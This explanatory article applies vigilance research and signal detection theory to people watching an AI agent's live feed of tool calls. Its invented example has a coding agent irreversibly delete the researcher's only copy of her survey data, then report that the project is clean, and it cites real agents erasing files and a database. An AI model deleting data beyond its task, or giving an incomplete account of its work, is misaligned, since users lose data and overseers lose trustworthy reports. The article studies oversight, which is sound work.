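# Watching autonomous agents: how attention declines and whether watching prepares a person to take over

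## What watching an agent run involves

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps by calling tools such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands), a web browser, or a file editor. A person gives it a goal, like repairing a program or buying museum tickets, and it then works for minutes or hours with little further instruction. Many agents show their work as it happens. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, says that when people program with an agent, the AI acts by itself "while you watch, redirect, or step away".

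*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites the European Union's AI Act, which makes human oversight a main safeguard for high-risk systems. Under the Act, overseers are expected to spot anomalies, resist their own tendency to trust the machine, and intervene. Psychologists asked whether people can do this when they studied radar operators in the 1940s, and others have since asked the same about people overseeing autopilots and self-driving cars.

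### The agent feed

An agent works in a loop. Its language model writes some text about what to do next and requests a tool call, which is a single action such as running a command or editing a file. The surrounding software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the model gives an answer without requesting a call. In a small example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a user wants some failing tests fixed. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, opens the source file and the test file, edits the source file, and runs the tests again. After these five tool calls, it ends with a sentence reporting that all three tests pass. A larger job, such as restructuring an application's login code, can take dozens of calls.

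The agent feed is the live display of these calls, their results and the agent's messages. It draws on a stream of events. AG-UI's *Events*, part of a protocol for connecting agents to user interfaces, sorts these into run progress, streaming text, tool calls, state changes and a few other types. In AG-UI's *Tool Calls*, a draft of the same protocol, a typical call appears as a card with the tool's name, and the details fill in as they arrive.

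Some feeds show much more. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. One side of its screen shows the plan, summaries of groups of actions and a line of text for each action. The other shows a live view of the browser and screenshots from earlier in the run. People who tried it found the text long and repetitive. This is hard to fix through design, because nearly every line is unremarkable in a feed detailed enough to expose every error. The watcher also does not know beforehand what an error will look like. A radar operator waits for one kind of blip, but a mistake in an agent feed can be a wrong date, a skipped page or an ordinary command aimed at the wrong folder.

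### An invented example

In an invented but ordinary example of the last of these, a researcher asks a coding agent to tidy an old data-analysis project by clearing out leftover files, updating the scripts and getting the tests to pass. The agent works for 40 minutes and makes 200 tool calls, one every 12 seconds. The first 149 are fine, including several that delete files nobody needs. Call 150, at minute 30, deletes a folder that holds the researcher's only copy of some survey data. The agent carries on for another ten minutes and 50 calls, then reports that the project is clean and the tests pass.

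Real agents have done comparable damage. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites deletions of users' files and an incident in which an agent from the software company Replit erased a database. An undo button does not always help. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, and the user can go back to that copy (Anthropic, *How Claude Code works*). But Anthropic warns that rewinding does not reverse what shell commands have done to files, and it tells developers who build on the same software that rewinding does not restore deleted directories. If the agent in the example used a shell command, the data are gone unless the researcher has another way to recover them.

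### Three ways of overseeing the run

The researcher can oversee this run in three ways. In passive watching, she follows the feed while the agent works without waiting for her. With approval prompts, the agent pauses before certain actions until she allows or refuses them. Or she can leave the agent alone and review the finished work.

At call 150, an approval prompt alerts her while the data still exist and holds the agent until she decides. If she is only watching, nothing alerts her or pauses the agent. The delete command has probably run by the time she sees it, so she can save the folder only by anticipating the deletion, perhaps from a message a call or two earlier in which the agent says it will clear out some old exports. Otherwise, she can only limit the damage. A reviewer who starts ten minutes later has the whole record and no time pressure, but she may see no sign of the missing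 data folder if she looks only at the code.

A finding about one of these ways of overseeing an agent may not hold for the others. For example, a characteristic failure of approval prompts is what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving but stop paying close attention to what they approve. A study of approval fatigue measures how people respond to a prompt, so it cannot show whether they would have looked at the same command without one. Experiments on reviewing finished code have the opposite limitation, because their participants have already sat down to look for mistakes.

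In practice, people mix all three. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers, who seldom watched their agents in real time and spoke mostly of reviewing results. They also set limits and drafted plans with the agent before it started. The software has been moving away from prompts. Claude Code's Manual mode asks for permission before editing files or running shell commands. Its Auto mode, now the default for interactive terminal sessions, leaves most of these decisions to a classifier, a program that reviews actions in the background and blocks risky ones instead of asking. Someone who never changes the settings will therefore see few prompts, and is a passive watcher if she watches at all. In the invented example, the classifier does not flag the additional deletion as risky.

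### Supervisory control and levels of automation

Engineers called this kind of work supervisory control long before language models existed. A person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it, and intervenes when needed. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the term to an analogy with managing staff, in which the supervisor gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger approaching and presses the button that reopens the doors, and their more serious ones are aircraft, ships and nuclear power plants.

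They describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the experience. They also note that the system is too complex and too automated for the supervisor to be aware of everything at once, a difficulty agent users will recognise. In normal operation this hardly matters, and keeping the lower levels out of sight is even efficient. But when something goes wrong, those hidden levels make it hard to tell what state the system is in.

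Automation is a matter of degree. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, introduced a ten-step scale from fully manual work to full automation while studying the remote control of undersea vehicles. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the scale by applying levels separately to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They also wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", which is why watching deserves study as a task in its own right. Levels of automation have since been applied to driving and, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts, to AI agents.

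*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It mainly argues that the level is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, so the same agent could do the same 200-call job at any of the five. The approver corresponds to someone answering approval prompts. The observer is close to a passive watcher, but has only activity logs and an emergency off-switch. A Claude Code user who is merely watching can do more, by pressing Escape to cancel the running call or typing a correction, which the agent reads as soon as the calls in progress finish. Passive watching describes what the person is doing at the moment, regardless of what the software permits.

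### Notice, judge, understand, act

Sheridan's short essay *Automation* lists the supervisor's functions again and adds diagnosing between monitoring and intervening. The addition is useful because people can see that something is wrong well before they know what it is. For a person watching an agent feed, going from monitoring to intervening involves four steps.

The first is to notice an anomaly. In the example, the researcher has to be looking at the screen around minute 30 and spot the delete command among similar lines.

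The researcher must then judge call 150, a command to delete a folder. The agent was right to delete several folders earlier, and the command gives this folder's name but not its contents. The agent's own description may also be wrong. One participant in the Magentic-UI study read in the log that the agent had put three items in an online shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held two. To judge the call properly, the researcher has to know what was in the folder or find out from somewhere other than the feed.

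Next she has to understand the current state. If she realises the mistake at minute 33, the agent has made another 15 calls in the meantime. She has to find out whether it has deleted anything else, whether the scripts now depend on files that no longer exist, and whether there is a copy on another machine. A person who had been doing the work by hand would already know much of this.

Finally, she stops the agent with one keypress. Recovering the data, and then either redirecting the agent or finishing the job herself, takes much longer. Takeover means this whole change from automated to human control, including the time needed to understand the situation.

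A watcher can fail at any of these four steps, and modest failure rates add up. If she got each step right nine times in ten, given success at the steps before it, she would get all four right only about two times in three.

### What can go wrong with a watcher

Research on older machines has identified three difficulties, and they bear on different steps.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in detecting rare signals as time on watch increases. It affects noticing. If it holds for agent feeds, the researcher is likelier to miss the delete command at minute 30 than she would have been at minute 3, even if she is trying hard throughout. (Signal detection theory distinguishes a watcher who has become worse at telling signals from other events from one who now wants more evidence before reporting a signal.)

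Complacency means checking an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. It can affect noticing, as when the researcher turns to her email after 149 good calls, and it can affect judging, as when she sees the command but doesn't look up what the folder held. By this standard, looking away from a reliable agent is sensible when its errors are rare and easy to repair, but harder to defend when the agent has access to the only copy of a dataset.

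The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have been monitoring automation intervene more slowly or less well than if they had been doing the task themselves. It mainly affects how well they understand the current state and how well they act. Researchers usually attribute it to a loss of situation awareness, a person's understanding of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Slides from SA Technologies, the firm of the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, divide the problem into trouble detecting that the system has failed and trouble working out what state it is in, so it also affects noticing. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the resulting irony that the more the automation does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when needed. Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper that AI agents now reproduce this irony, though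 much of their argument relies on research into other kinds of automation.

This raises two questions. The first is how quickly attention to an agent feed declines. In the example, that means how much more likely the researcher would have been to catch the deletion if it had come at the start of the run. The second is whether someone who has only watched can take over when the agent goes wrong. Suppose an alarm sounds at call 151, so the researcher is sure to notice the problem. After half an hour of watching the feed, she may know the state of the project almost as well as if she had done the work herself, or hardly better than a colleague who has just walked in.

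## How detection falls during a long watch

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why radar operators on its aircraft were missing German submarines. He examined the operators' working conditions and then reproduced them in a laboratory, with a plain dial in place of the radar screen (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, 2025). A hand moved round the dial in small jumps, one a second. Occasionally it made a double jump, and the observer had to press a button.

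A full watch lasted two hours. The double jumps came at irregular intervals, 12 in each half-hour, so about 1 jump in 150 was a signal.

Detection fell by about ten percentage points after the first half-hour and only slowly after that. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces curves from three laboratories that each showed observers about 30 signals an hour. On one curve, detection falls from about 85% to about 75%. The other two start near 70% and end just above 50%, one after 80 minutes and the other after two hours. An observer whose detection rate falls from 85% to 75% misses 25 signals in every hundred instead of 15, which is two-thirds more.

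Mackworth also found that a half-hour break or a telephone call during the watch reduced or removed the decline, as did telling people how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive made no difference.

The researcher watching her coding agent is in some ways in a similar position to Mackworth's observers. One of the agent's 200 calls, the deletion, is bad, which is close to the clock's rate of one jump in 150. It comes at minute 30, around the time when most of the decline in his observers' detection had already happened. If her detection fell as theirs did, her chance of catching the deletion would be about ten points lower than at the start. But her events arrive 12 times more slowly, they are text that stays on the screen, and nobody has told her what a bad one looks like. Whether these differences help or hurt her depends on what declines during a watch.

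### Failing to see a signal and declining to report it

Detections can drop for several reasons, and nobody can tell which from the detections alone. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent made this point at a symposium on vigilance in 1961. His colleague Colquhoun had noticed in some of his own studies that false reports of signals rose and fell with correct ones. If observers had only become worse at seeing the signal, they would have had no reason to make fewer false reports. Broadbent suspected that they had become more reluctant to report anything doubtful. According to Klein and Feltmate, he explained signal detection theory when another participant misunderstood him.

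In this theory, each event gives the observer evidence that it is a signal. The amount of evidence varies because both displays and people are noisy, so an ordinary event occasionally looks suspicious and a real signal occasionally looks ordinary. The usual version assumes that the evidence from ordinary events and the evidence from signals each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with the same width but a higher centre for signals. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds their cutoff.

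An experimenter cannot see any of this directly, but can work it out from two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of signals that the observer reports. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of ordinary events that the observer wrongly reports as signals. Put the centre of the ordinary events at 0, the centre of the signals at d' and the cutoff at k. Write z(P) for the point on a standard normal curve that has a proportion P of the area below it, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A proportion F of ordinary events lies above the cutoff, which means that k = −z(F). A proportion H of signals lies above it, which means that d' − k = z(H). Adding the two equations gives

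d' = z(H) − z(F)

The response criterion, c, is the distance from the point halfway between the two centres to the cutoff. That distance is k − d'/2, which works out as

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

When c is 0, the observer is as likely to miss a signal as to raise a false alarm over an ordinary event. When c is positive, the observer needs more evidence to report a signal than when c is 0.

Suppose an observer catches 90% of signals early in a watch and 70% later. The table gives three ways this could happen.

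| Observer | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the watch | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Later, more reluctant to report | 0.70 | 0.01 | 2.85 | 0.90 |
| Later, worse at discriminating | 0.70 | 0.05 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| Later, not attending 22% of the time | 0.70 | 0.039 | 2.29 | 0.62 |

The reluctant observer can still tell signals from other events almost as well as before. She has raised her cutoff from 1.64 to 2.33 standard deviations above the average ordinary event, so she misses some signals she would have caught and avoids most of her earlier false alarms. The observer who discriminates worse has kept the cutoff at 1.64, but the signals now stand out less. Her c also rises, because c is measured from halfway between the averages for ordinary events and signals, and that point has moved down. In an agent run of 200 calls, the reluctant observer would query about two good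 calls and the other about ten. An experimenter needs those false alarms to tell the two observers apart.

The last row covers lapses of attention. In 1963 the psychologists Jerison and Pickett suggested that an observer also decides, from moment to moment, whether to attend to the display at all. Suppose an observer performs exactly as well as at the start for 78% of the time, and spends the rest thinking about something else and reporting nothing. The formulas then give a lower d' and a higher c, although neither changed while she was watching. This case caused trouble for decades because it looks like a mixture of the other two, a drop in sensitivity and a stricter criterion.

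Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that most vigilance research still relies on single measures such as the detection rate, which cannot tell any of these cases apart.

### What makes the decline steeper

Two teams applied signal detection theory to vigilance in 1963 and disagreed about whether sensitivity, measured by d', falls during a watch. Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a clock whose hand moved continuously, with a brief pause as the signal, and found that d' fell. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that d' held steady while the criterion became stricter, meaning that observers needed stronger evidence before reporting a signal. Two years later, they again found no fall in d', using a light that flashed every 3.5 seconds and was occasionally a little brighter.

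In 1977 John Swets, who had helped develop the theory, reviewed about 30 further applications of it. He concluded that a stricter criterion almost always explains part of the decline and frequently explains all of it. Where studies found a significant loss of sensitivity, it was around 20%. For the early observer in the table, a loss of that size would lower d' from 2.93 to 2.34 and, if false alarms stayed at 5%, would lower hits from 90% to 76%.

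Raja Parasuraman proposed in 1979 that sensitivity falls only when a task combines a high event rate with a load on memory. A high rate means at least one event, whether or not it is a signal, every 2.5 seconds. The load on memory arises in what he called a successive task, where the observer has to compare each event with a remembered standard. In a simultaneous task, everything needed for the judgement is present at once.

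His own experiment shows the difference. In the simultaneous task, people heard bursts of noise and listened for a tone hidden in one of them. In the successive task, they heard a series of tones and listened for one that was slightly louder, which they could recognise only by remembering the others. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. Hits and false alarms both fell in every combination of task and speed, which points to a stricter criterion. But d' fell only in the successive task at 30 sounds a minute.

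See, Howe, Warm and Dember (1995) tested this rule more broadly in a meta-analysis of 42 studies, published between 1980 and 1992, with 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they divided the drop in sensitivity between the first and last periods of the watch by a measure of the variability in the data. They also separated sensory tasks, in which the signal is a physical change such as a brighter light, from cognitive tasks, which use letters, digits or other symbols. The average effect was 0.71, and sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, including many in which Parasuraman's rule predicted no loss. Klein and Feltmate reproduce the breakdown, which covers 136 of the conditions. The table gives the average effect for each kind of task, with the number of conditions in brackets.

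| Kind of task | Effect at a low event rate | Effect at a high event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory, no memory load (simultaneous) | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Sensory, with memory load (successive) | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Cognitive, no memory load (simultaneous) | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Cognitive, with memory load (successive) | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

In a regression on the same data, the effect of event rate depended on both the type of task and whether it loaded memory. When events came faster, the predicted loss was much larger in sensory tasks that loaded memory and in symbolic tasks that did not. Speed made little difference in sensory tasks that did not load memory and in symbolic tasks that did, and the predicted loss in these was slightly smaller at high rates.

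An agent feed that delivers a call every 12 seconds has a low event rate, although a burst of quick file reads can push it over Parasuraman's threshold for a while. The feed consists of symbols, and it loads memory because the researcher has to compare each call with what she asked for and what she knows about her own folders. Only four conditions in the meta-analysis's breakdown combined symbols with a slow pace, and three of them also loaded memory. These three average a loss of 0.78, which is no smaller than in the fast tasks, but three conditions from the 1980s or early 1990s are weak evidence for a prediction about coding agents.

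The statistical evidence is mixed on whether signal salience, which is how much a signal stands out from its surroundings, also matters. One would expect it to, since an operator at the end of a shift is more likely to overlook a faint blip than a large flashing one. In the 1995 meta-analysis, salience did not significantly predict how far sensitivity fell, but *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* (Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues, 2017) cites a later experiment by the same group in which salience did affect sensitivity.

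How long a signal lasts may be more important for agent feeds. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when the signal stays on the display until someone notices it. Mackworth's double jump lasted only an instant, but a line in an agent feed usually remains, and the researcher can scroll back to it. This gives her a second chance to notice the deletion, though not to prevent it. However, each new call pushes the line further up the screen, so it does not stay in view.

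The last factor is signal probability, the share of events that are signals. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger. The proportion of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. When signals were more common, people responded more readily, making more hits and more false alarms. As the watch went on, they became less ready to respond, especially when signals were rare, but d' did not change. *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, a 2025 conference poster, tested 56 people on a stream of images in which 10%, 15% or 20% were targets, and again found a robust fall in detection. Even the 10% rate is 20 times the rate of the researcher's one bad call.

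### Whether sensitivity really falls

For about 20 years after the meta-analysis, many psychologists accepted that people on watch gradually become less able to tell signals from other events. Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged this in 2016. They argued that in many modern vigilance tasks, signals are so easy to distinguish that observers make almost no false alarms even at the start. If observers adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, hits and false alarms should both fall. But when false alarms are already near zero, they can barely decrease, so only hits drop, and the calculated d' falls as if sensitivity had declined.

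This error can be large. Suppose that d' is 4 throughout a watch and that the observer becomes stricter, so that hits fall from 90% to 70%. The false-alarm rate then falls from about 0.33% to 0.03%. With 200 ordinary events in each period, the experimenter can expect less than one false alarm per period and may well record none. If there are none, the experimenter has to substitute a small rate, say 0.25%, in both periods, because z(0) is infinite. The calculated d' then drops from 4.09 to 3.33, even though the true d' is still 4.

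To get around the problem, Thomson and colleagues designed a task that tempted people into false alarms. Participants watched a stream of words and responded to any four-legged animal. For one group, all the remaining words named everyday objects. For the other group, lures replaced a few of the objects. The lures named creatures without four legs and appeared as often as the targets. When the experimenters counted all the non-targets together, sensitivity appeared to fall in both groups, as usual. When they compared targets only with lures, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity no longer fell. *Can vigilance tasks be administered online* (2019) repeated the word task with 130 people in a laboratory and replicated the results when it used nonparametric and corrected versions of the signal detection measures.

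Fraulini and colleagues had by then published a rebuttal. They objected that the word task was not suited to measuring sensitivity and that Thomson and colleagues had passed over much of the earlier literature. They also rightly noted that very low false-alarm rates distort the criterion as well as d', since both come from the same model, so a critic cannot use them to dismiss one result and keep the other. This weakens the case for a pure criterion shift, but it does not restore support for the older findings of sensitivity loss. Klein and Feltmate accept that floor effects and lapses can produce a false loss of sensitivity, but they consider a wholesale rejection unwarranted and want someone to redo the taxonomic work with methods that avoid the artefact.

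One such method, used by McCarley and Yamani (2021), varies the strength of the stimulus from trial to trial and plots how often people say yes at each strength. A yes-or-no task at a single strength yields only H and F, which are too few numbers to estimate sensitivity, criterion, lapses and guessing separately. The plot is an S-shaped curve, and each possible cause of the decline changes it in a different way. A stricter criterion shifts the curve sideways, because people need a stronger stimulus before they respond. A loss of sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses of attention lower the top of the curve, because people then miss even the most obvious signals, and guesses during those lapses set the height of the bottom.

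In 99 young adults, McCarley and Yamani found a stricter criterion, more lapses and some loss of sensitivity. Later work has cast doubt on the loss of sensitivity. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, applied the curves to existing data from 553 people who had taken a different attention test. Conventional measures had shown a highly significant loss of sensitivity in that test, but according to Klein and Feltmate, the curves showed evidence of lapses instead.

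In the largest experiment designed to test why detection falls, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) had 356 people watch pairs of small marks for an unusually wide gap. The marks were embedded in moving visual noise and shown at 40 pairs a minute, because a loss of sensitivity should be most likely under those conditions. The paper, *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, reports decisive evidence that people became stricter about reporting a wide gap and lapsed more often, and decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported such a loss and traced the result to a badly specified model. Sensitivity may still fall in some tasks. But studies using the best recent method have repeatedly failed to find a loss, even in a task built to produce one, and the older evidence relied on measures that lapses and scarce false alarms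 can distort.

Someone watching an agent with a stricter criterion misses borderline cases, such as the fatal delete command, which looks much like several earlier deletions that were fine. During a lapse in attention, she can miss anything, including a command that would have alarmed her if she had been reading.

The findings above come from research with marks, tones and flashes. Research with symbols has been much less consistent, and some early experiments found that detection improved over time. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, argue that some of these tasks were unsuitable for signal detection analysis. If the signal is a pair of digits that differ by no more than one, the evidence is clear to anyone paying attention, so errors are more likely to be guesses or slips.

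Their own task comes closer than most to reading a feed. They asked 200 people online to imagine being cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds, four three-digit numbers appeared, each representing the activity on one server. Normal activity averaged 490 and malicious activity 510, with enough scatter that any single number could come from either. People had to judge the four numbers together and press the space bar if they suspected an attack. One screen in five showed an attack, and the watch lasted 12 minutes.

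Among the 180 people with usable data, the hit rate fell by about one percentage point between the first and last four minutes, and the data were compatible with no fall. But in the underlying model, the estimated share of time in which people had lapsed rose from 5% to 7%, and people became less inclined to guess that there was an attack when they lapsed. The estimated share of attacks that people missed because of a lapse roughly doubled, from 1.5% to 3%. People also became slightly better at averaging the numbers, which offset some of the effect of the lapses.

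This is only mildly encouraging for people who watch agents. Twelve minutes is shorter than most agent runs worth watching, and the participants knew exactly what they were looking for. They also had something to report about eight times a minute, whereas someone watching an agent might wait half an hour for one bad call.

### Why rare signals are missed from the start

The vigilance decrement is a decline from a watcher's own earlier performance, which may already have been poor. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), using an artificial version of airport baggage screening in which people looked for tools among other objects. When half of the images contained a tool, people missed about 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed about 30% and gave up their searches sooner. This prevalence effect depends on how rare the targets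 are, not on how long someone has been searching. It can therefore affect a watcher in the first few minutes, as soon as she believes that targets are rare.

Laboratory experiments may hide some of the effect early on. In the cybersecurity task, half of the practice screens showed an attack, compared with a fifth of the real ones. In the 1970s the psychologist Craig reviewed 30 published studies and found that observers tended to report too many signals at first and then adjust downwards. This would account for much of the growing strictness. Someone who already trusts her agent might be strict from the beginning, and her detection might then decline very little during a run.

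Some strictness is reasonable. Suppose that the researcher's hit rate is 90% and her false-alarm rate is 5%, as for the early observer above. In a run with one bad call among 200, she would raise about 11 alarms, and ten of them would be false. Signal detection theory gives the cutoff that would serve her best. She should report a call when the evidence before her is at least β times as likely to come from a bad call as from a good one, where

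β = [(1 − p) / p] × [(value of passing a good call + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

and p is the proportion of calls that are bad. For two normal curves of equal width, this puts the best criterion at

c = ln(β) / d'

With p at 1 in 200, the first bracket is 199. If a miss and a false alarm matter equally, the second bracket is 1. With a d' of 2.93, the best criterion is then ln(199)/2.93, or about 1.81. A watcher who adopted it would almost never raise a false alarm, but would catch only 36% of bad calls. The results are very different when the stakes are higher.

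| How much more a bad call matters than a good one | Best c | Bad calls caught | Good calls queried per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 1.81 | 36% | 0.1 |
| 20 times | 0.79 | 75% | 2.4 |
| 200 times | 0.00 | 93% | 14 |

A watcher who misses most bad calls may be attentive and rational if bad calls are easy to repair. If they are also hard to recognise, she will miss even more. When misses and false alarms are equally bad, an ideal watcher with a d' (a measure of how well she can tell bad calls from good ones) of 2.17 catches about 9% of bad calls.

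By the same formula, the early observer, with a c of 0.18, behaves as if a bad call mattered about 117 times as much as a good one. The reluctant observer, who has a stricter criterion with a c of 0.90, behaves as if it mattered about 15 times as much. The stakes do not change during the watch, so at least one of these criteria must be wrong for the job.

For the researcher, losing the only copy of her survey data would surely be worse than making 200 unnecessary glances at a folder, so the best criterion for call 150 is at or below zero. Very few of the other calls deserve that much suspicion, because reading a file doesn't harm it and she can usually reverse an edit. An ideal watcher would therefore keep a high criterion for most of the feed and lower it sharply whenever the agent was about to delete something. The experiments described here mostly used one kind of signal, with a fixed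 importance, so they offer little evidence on whether anyone can do this for 40 minutes.

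## Why attention declines, and whether it does so outside the laboratory

When the researcher's attention lapses at minute 30, she may have used up her ability to concentrate, or she may have found something more interesting to think about. The two explanations call for opposite changes to the feed. Showing fewer lines should help if she is worn out from reading 149 tool calls, but it would make the job even duller if she is bored. Psychologists still disagree about which explanation is closer to the truth. Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, write that there is no consensus on the decrement despite a wealth of research.

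Early theorists blamed the decline on low arousal. They thought a monotonous display under-stimulates the brain, which then becomes less ready to respond. Mackworth's finding that amphetamine reduced the decline fits this idea. But in 1982 Davies and Parasuraman noted that heart rate and skin conductance, two classic measures of arousal, do not reliably track vigilance. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* also points out that low arousal does not explain why people find watching so tiring and stressful.

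### Running out of resources

Resource theory is based on the fact that watching is tiring. According to the theory, watching uses up limited mental resources faster than they can recover. The theory's best-known statement is *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008).

People rate vigilance tasks as hard work, and in some experiments their performance falls faster when the task is more demanding. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite a brain-scanning study in which blood flow through a network of frontal and parietal regions was lower after the task than before it. This reduction accompanied a decline in performance. However, people who had stopped trying might show the same reduction, so we cannot tell exhaustion from loss of interest by blood flow alone.

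Rewards are a bigger problem for resource theory. The prospect of money should not refill a supply that has run out, yet *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* found that it can lessen the decline. Hemmerich and colleagues note that rewards improve performance only briefly, so resource theorists could reply that people may have a reserve they draw on when the reward is worth it. One proposal is that this reserve is glycogen, a form of sugar stored in the brain's support cells, but there is still little evidence for it.

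The effect of short interruptions is also hard to explain if attention declines because a supply of mental resources runs out. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. Thirty seconds seems very little time for an exhausted supply to recover.

Part of the difficulty is that nobody has established what the resource is. Some critics have treated it as a general reserve of willpower, but Helton and Russell (2015) object that resource theory concerns the specific executive processes that control what a person attends to and does. Working memory is a plausible candidate, though support for this more specific version is also mixed. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites an experiment in which accuracy fell further over time when people had to remember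 locations, but Hemmerich and colleagues cite another that found no effect of memory load.

### Boredom and automatic responding

Robertson, Manly and their colleagues thought that vigilance tasks demand too little, and that the monotony leads people to withdraw their attention and carry on mechanically. This explanation became known as the mindlessness theory. In 1997 they introduced a test in which digits appear one at a time and the person presses a key for every digit except one, such as 3. Pressing becomes a habit, and people sometimes press for the 3 as well. Patients with more severe brain injuries made more of these errors, as did people who reported more everyday slips of attention.

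Some results fit this theory much better than they fit depletion. Hemmerich and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did worse on an undemanding task than when they did two tasks at once, and others in which performance improved when the task became more varied or engaging. Strayer, Robison and Unsworth (2023) conclude from earlier studies that people typically find it harder to keep their attention on easy, repetitive tasks than on challenging ones.

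Grier and colleagues (2003) tested the mindlessness theory by comparing two versions of a vigilance task. In the ordinary version, people pressed a key for the rare signals. In the other, which used Robertson's format, they pressed for everything except the signals. Detection declined in both versions. If routine pressing made people mindless, the second version should have felt less demanding, but people reported equally high workload and stress in both. This is the hardest result for the theory to explain, although its supporters can answer that forcing oneself to attend to something dull is hard work.

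Robertson's test resembles answering a long series of approval prompts more than watching a feed. A person who has allowed 50 commands may allow the next one out of habit. A passive watcher has no such habit because she doesn't respond to ordinary calls.

### Mind wandering and the value of paying attention

In a third explanation, attentional resources are still limited, but they don't run out. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015), in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*, suggest that the total stays constant and that the mind wanders by default. Keeping resources on the task takes executive control, which weakens over time, so a growing share goes to unrelated thoughts.

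Researchers usually measure mind wandering with thought probes, interrupting people to ask what they are thinking about. In some laboratory studies, people report more unrelated thoughts as the task goes on. They also report more during easy tasks than during difficult ones, according to *Relationships between mind wandering and attentional control abilities* (2015).

The theory also predicts that executive control declines during a watch. Experimenters often measure control by asking people which way an arrow points while other arrows beside it point the opposite way. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* found that control and vigilance decline together. But the correlation between the two declines is fairly small, and Hemmerich and colleagues cite another study in which control did not decline.

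It is also unclear how much stray thoughts impair performance. In 1966, Antrobus and colleagues gave male students a fake news report saying they had lost their exemption from the Vietnam War draft. In the vigilance task that followed, these students reported more unrelated thoughts than a control group but performed about as well.

Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues offered a fourth explanation in 2013. They argued that people weigh the benefit of staying on a task against the value of whatever else they could be doing, usually without being aware of it. On this view, the researcher's attention drifts because she has seen nothing useful in the feed for half an hour and might find something useful in her email. This opportunity-cost account easily explains why money helps, but has more trouble explaining why it helps only briefly, and why people driving automated cars become worse at detecting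 critical events even when their own safety is at stake. Its defenders could reply that the drivers thought the danger was remote. But unless someone measures those judgements separately, the theory can fit almost any result.

The four explanations are compatible, and Klein and Feltmate expect that several often operate at once. One experiment found a pronounced decline in attention when mental load was low or high but none when it was intermediate, which suggests that either too little or too much work can cause the decline. Later studies have not always replicated this result.

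### What each explanation predicts for an agent feed

Suppose the researcher can choose between two displays of the same 40-minute run. The dense feed shows all 200 calls with their results, and the sparse feed shows a one-line summary every few minutes. None of the theorists had agents in mind, so the predictions in the table are extrapolations.

| Explanation | Dense feed | Sparse feed |
|---|---|---|
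| Depletion | Steep decline, because she has to compare every call with what she remembers | Slower decline, because there is less to process |
| Mindlessness | Decline if the calls look alike, less if they vary | Early decline, because almost nothing happens |
| Weakening control | Less wandering at first, but each lapse costs more because the task needs most of her attention | More wandering, but she can spare some attention without missing much |
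| Opportunity cost | She stops reading once most lines prove worthless | She turns to other work, but may check back if the summaries are informative |

All four explanations predict that attention to a long, dense and repetitive feed will decline. They differ mainly on whether showing less text would help. The invented run has a lot of text but hardly any problems, so watching it could be both tiring and boring. A sparse feed also has a drawback unrelated to attention, since a summary such as "removed leftover files" might hide the deletion from even the most alert reader.

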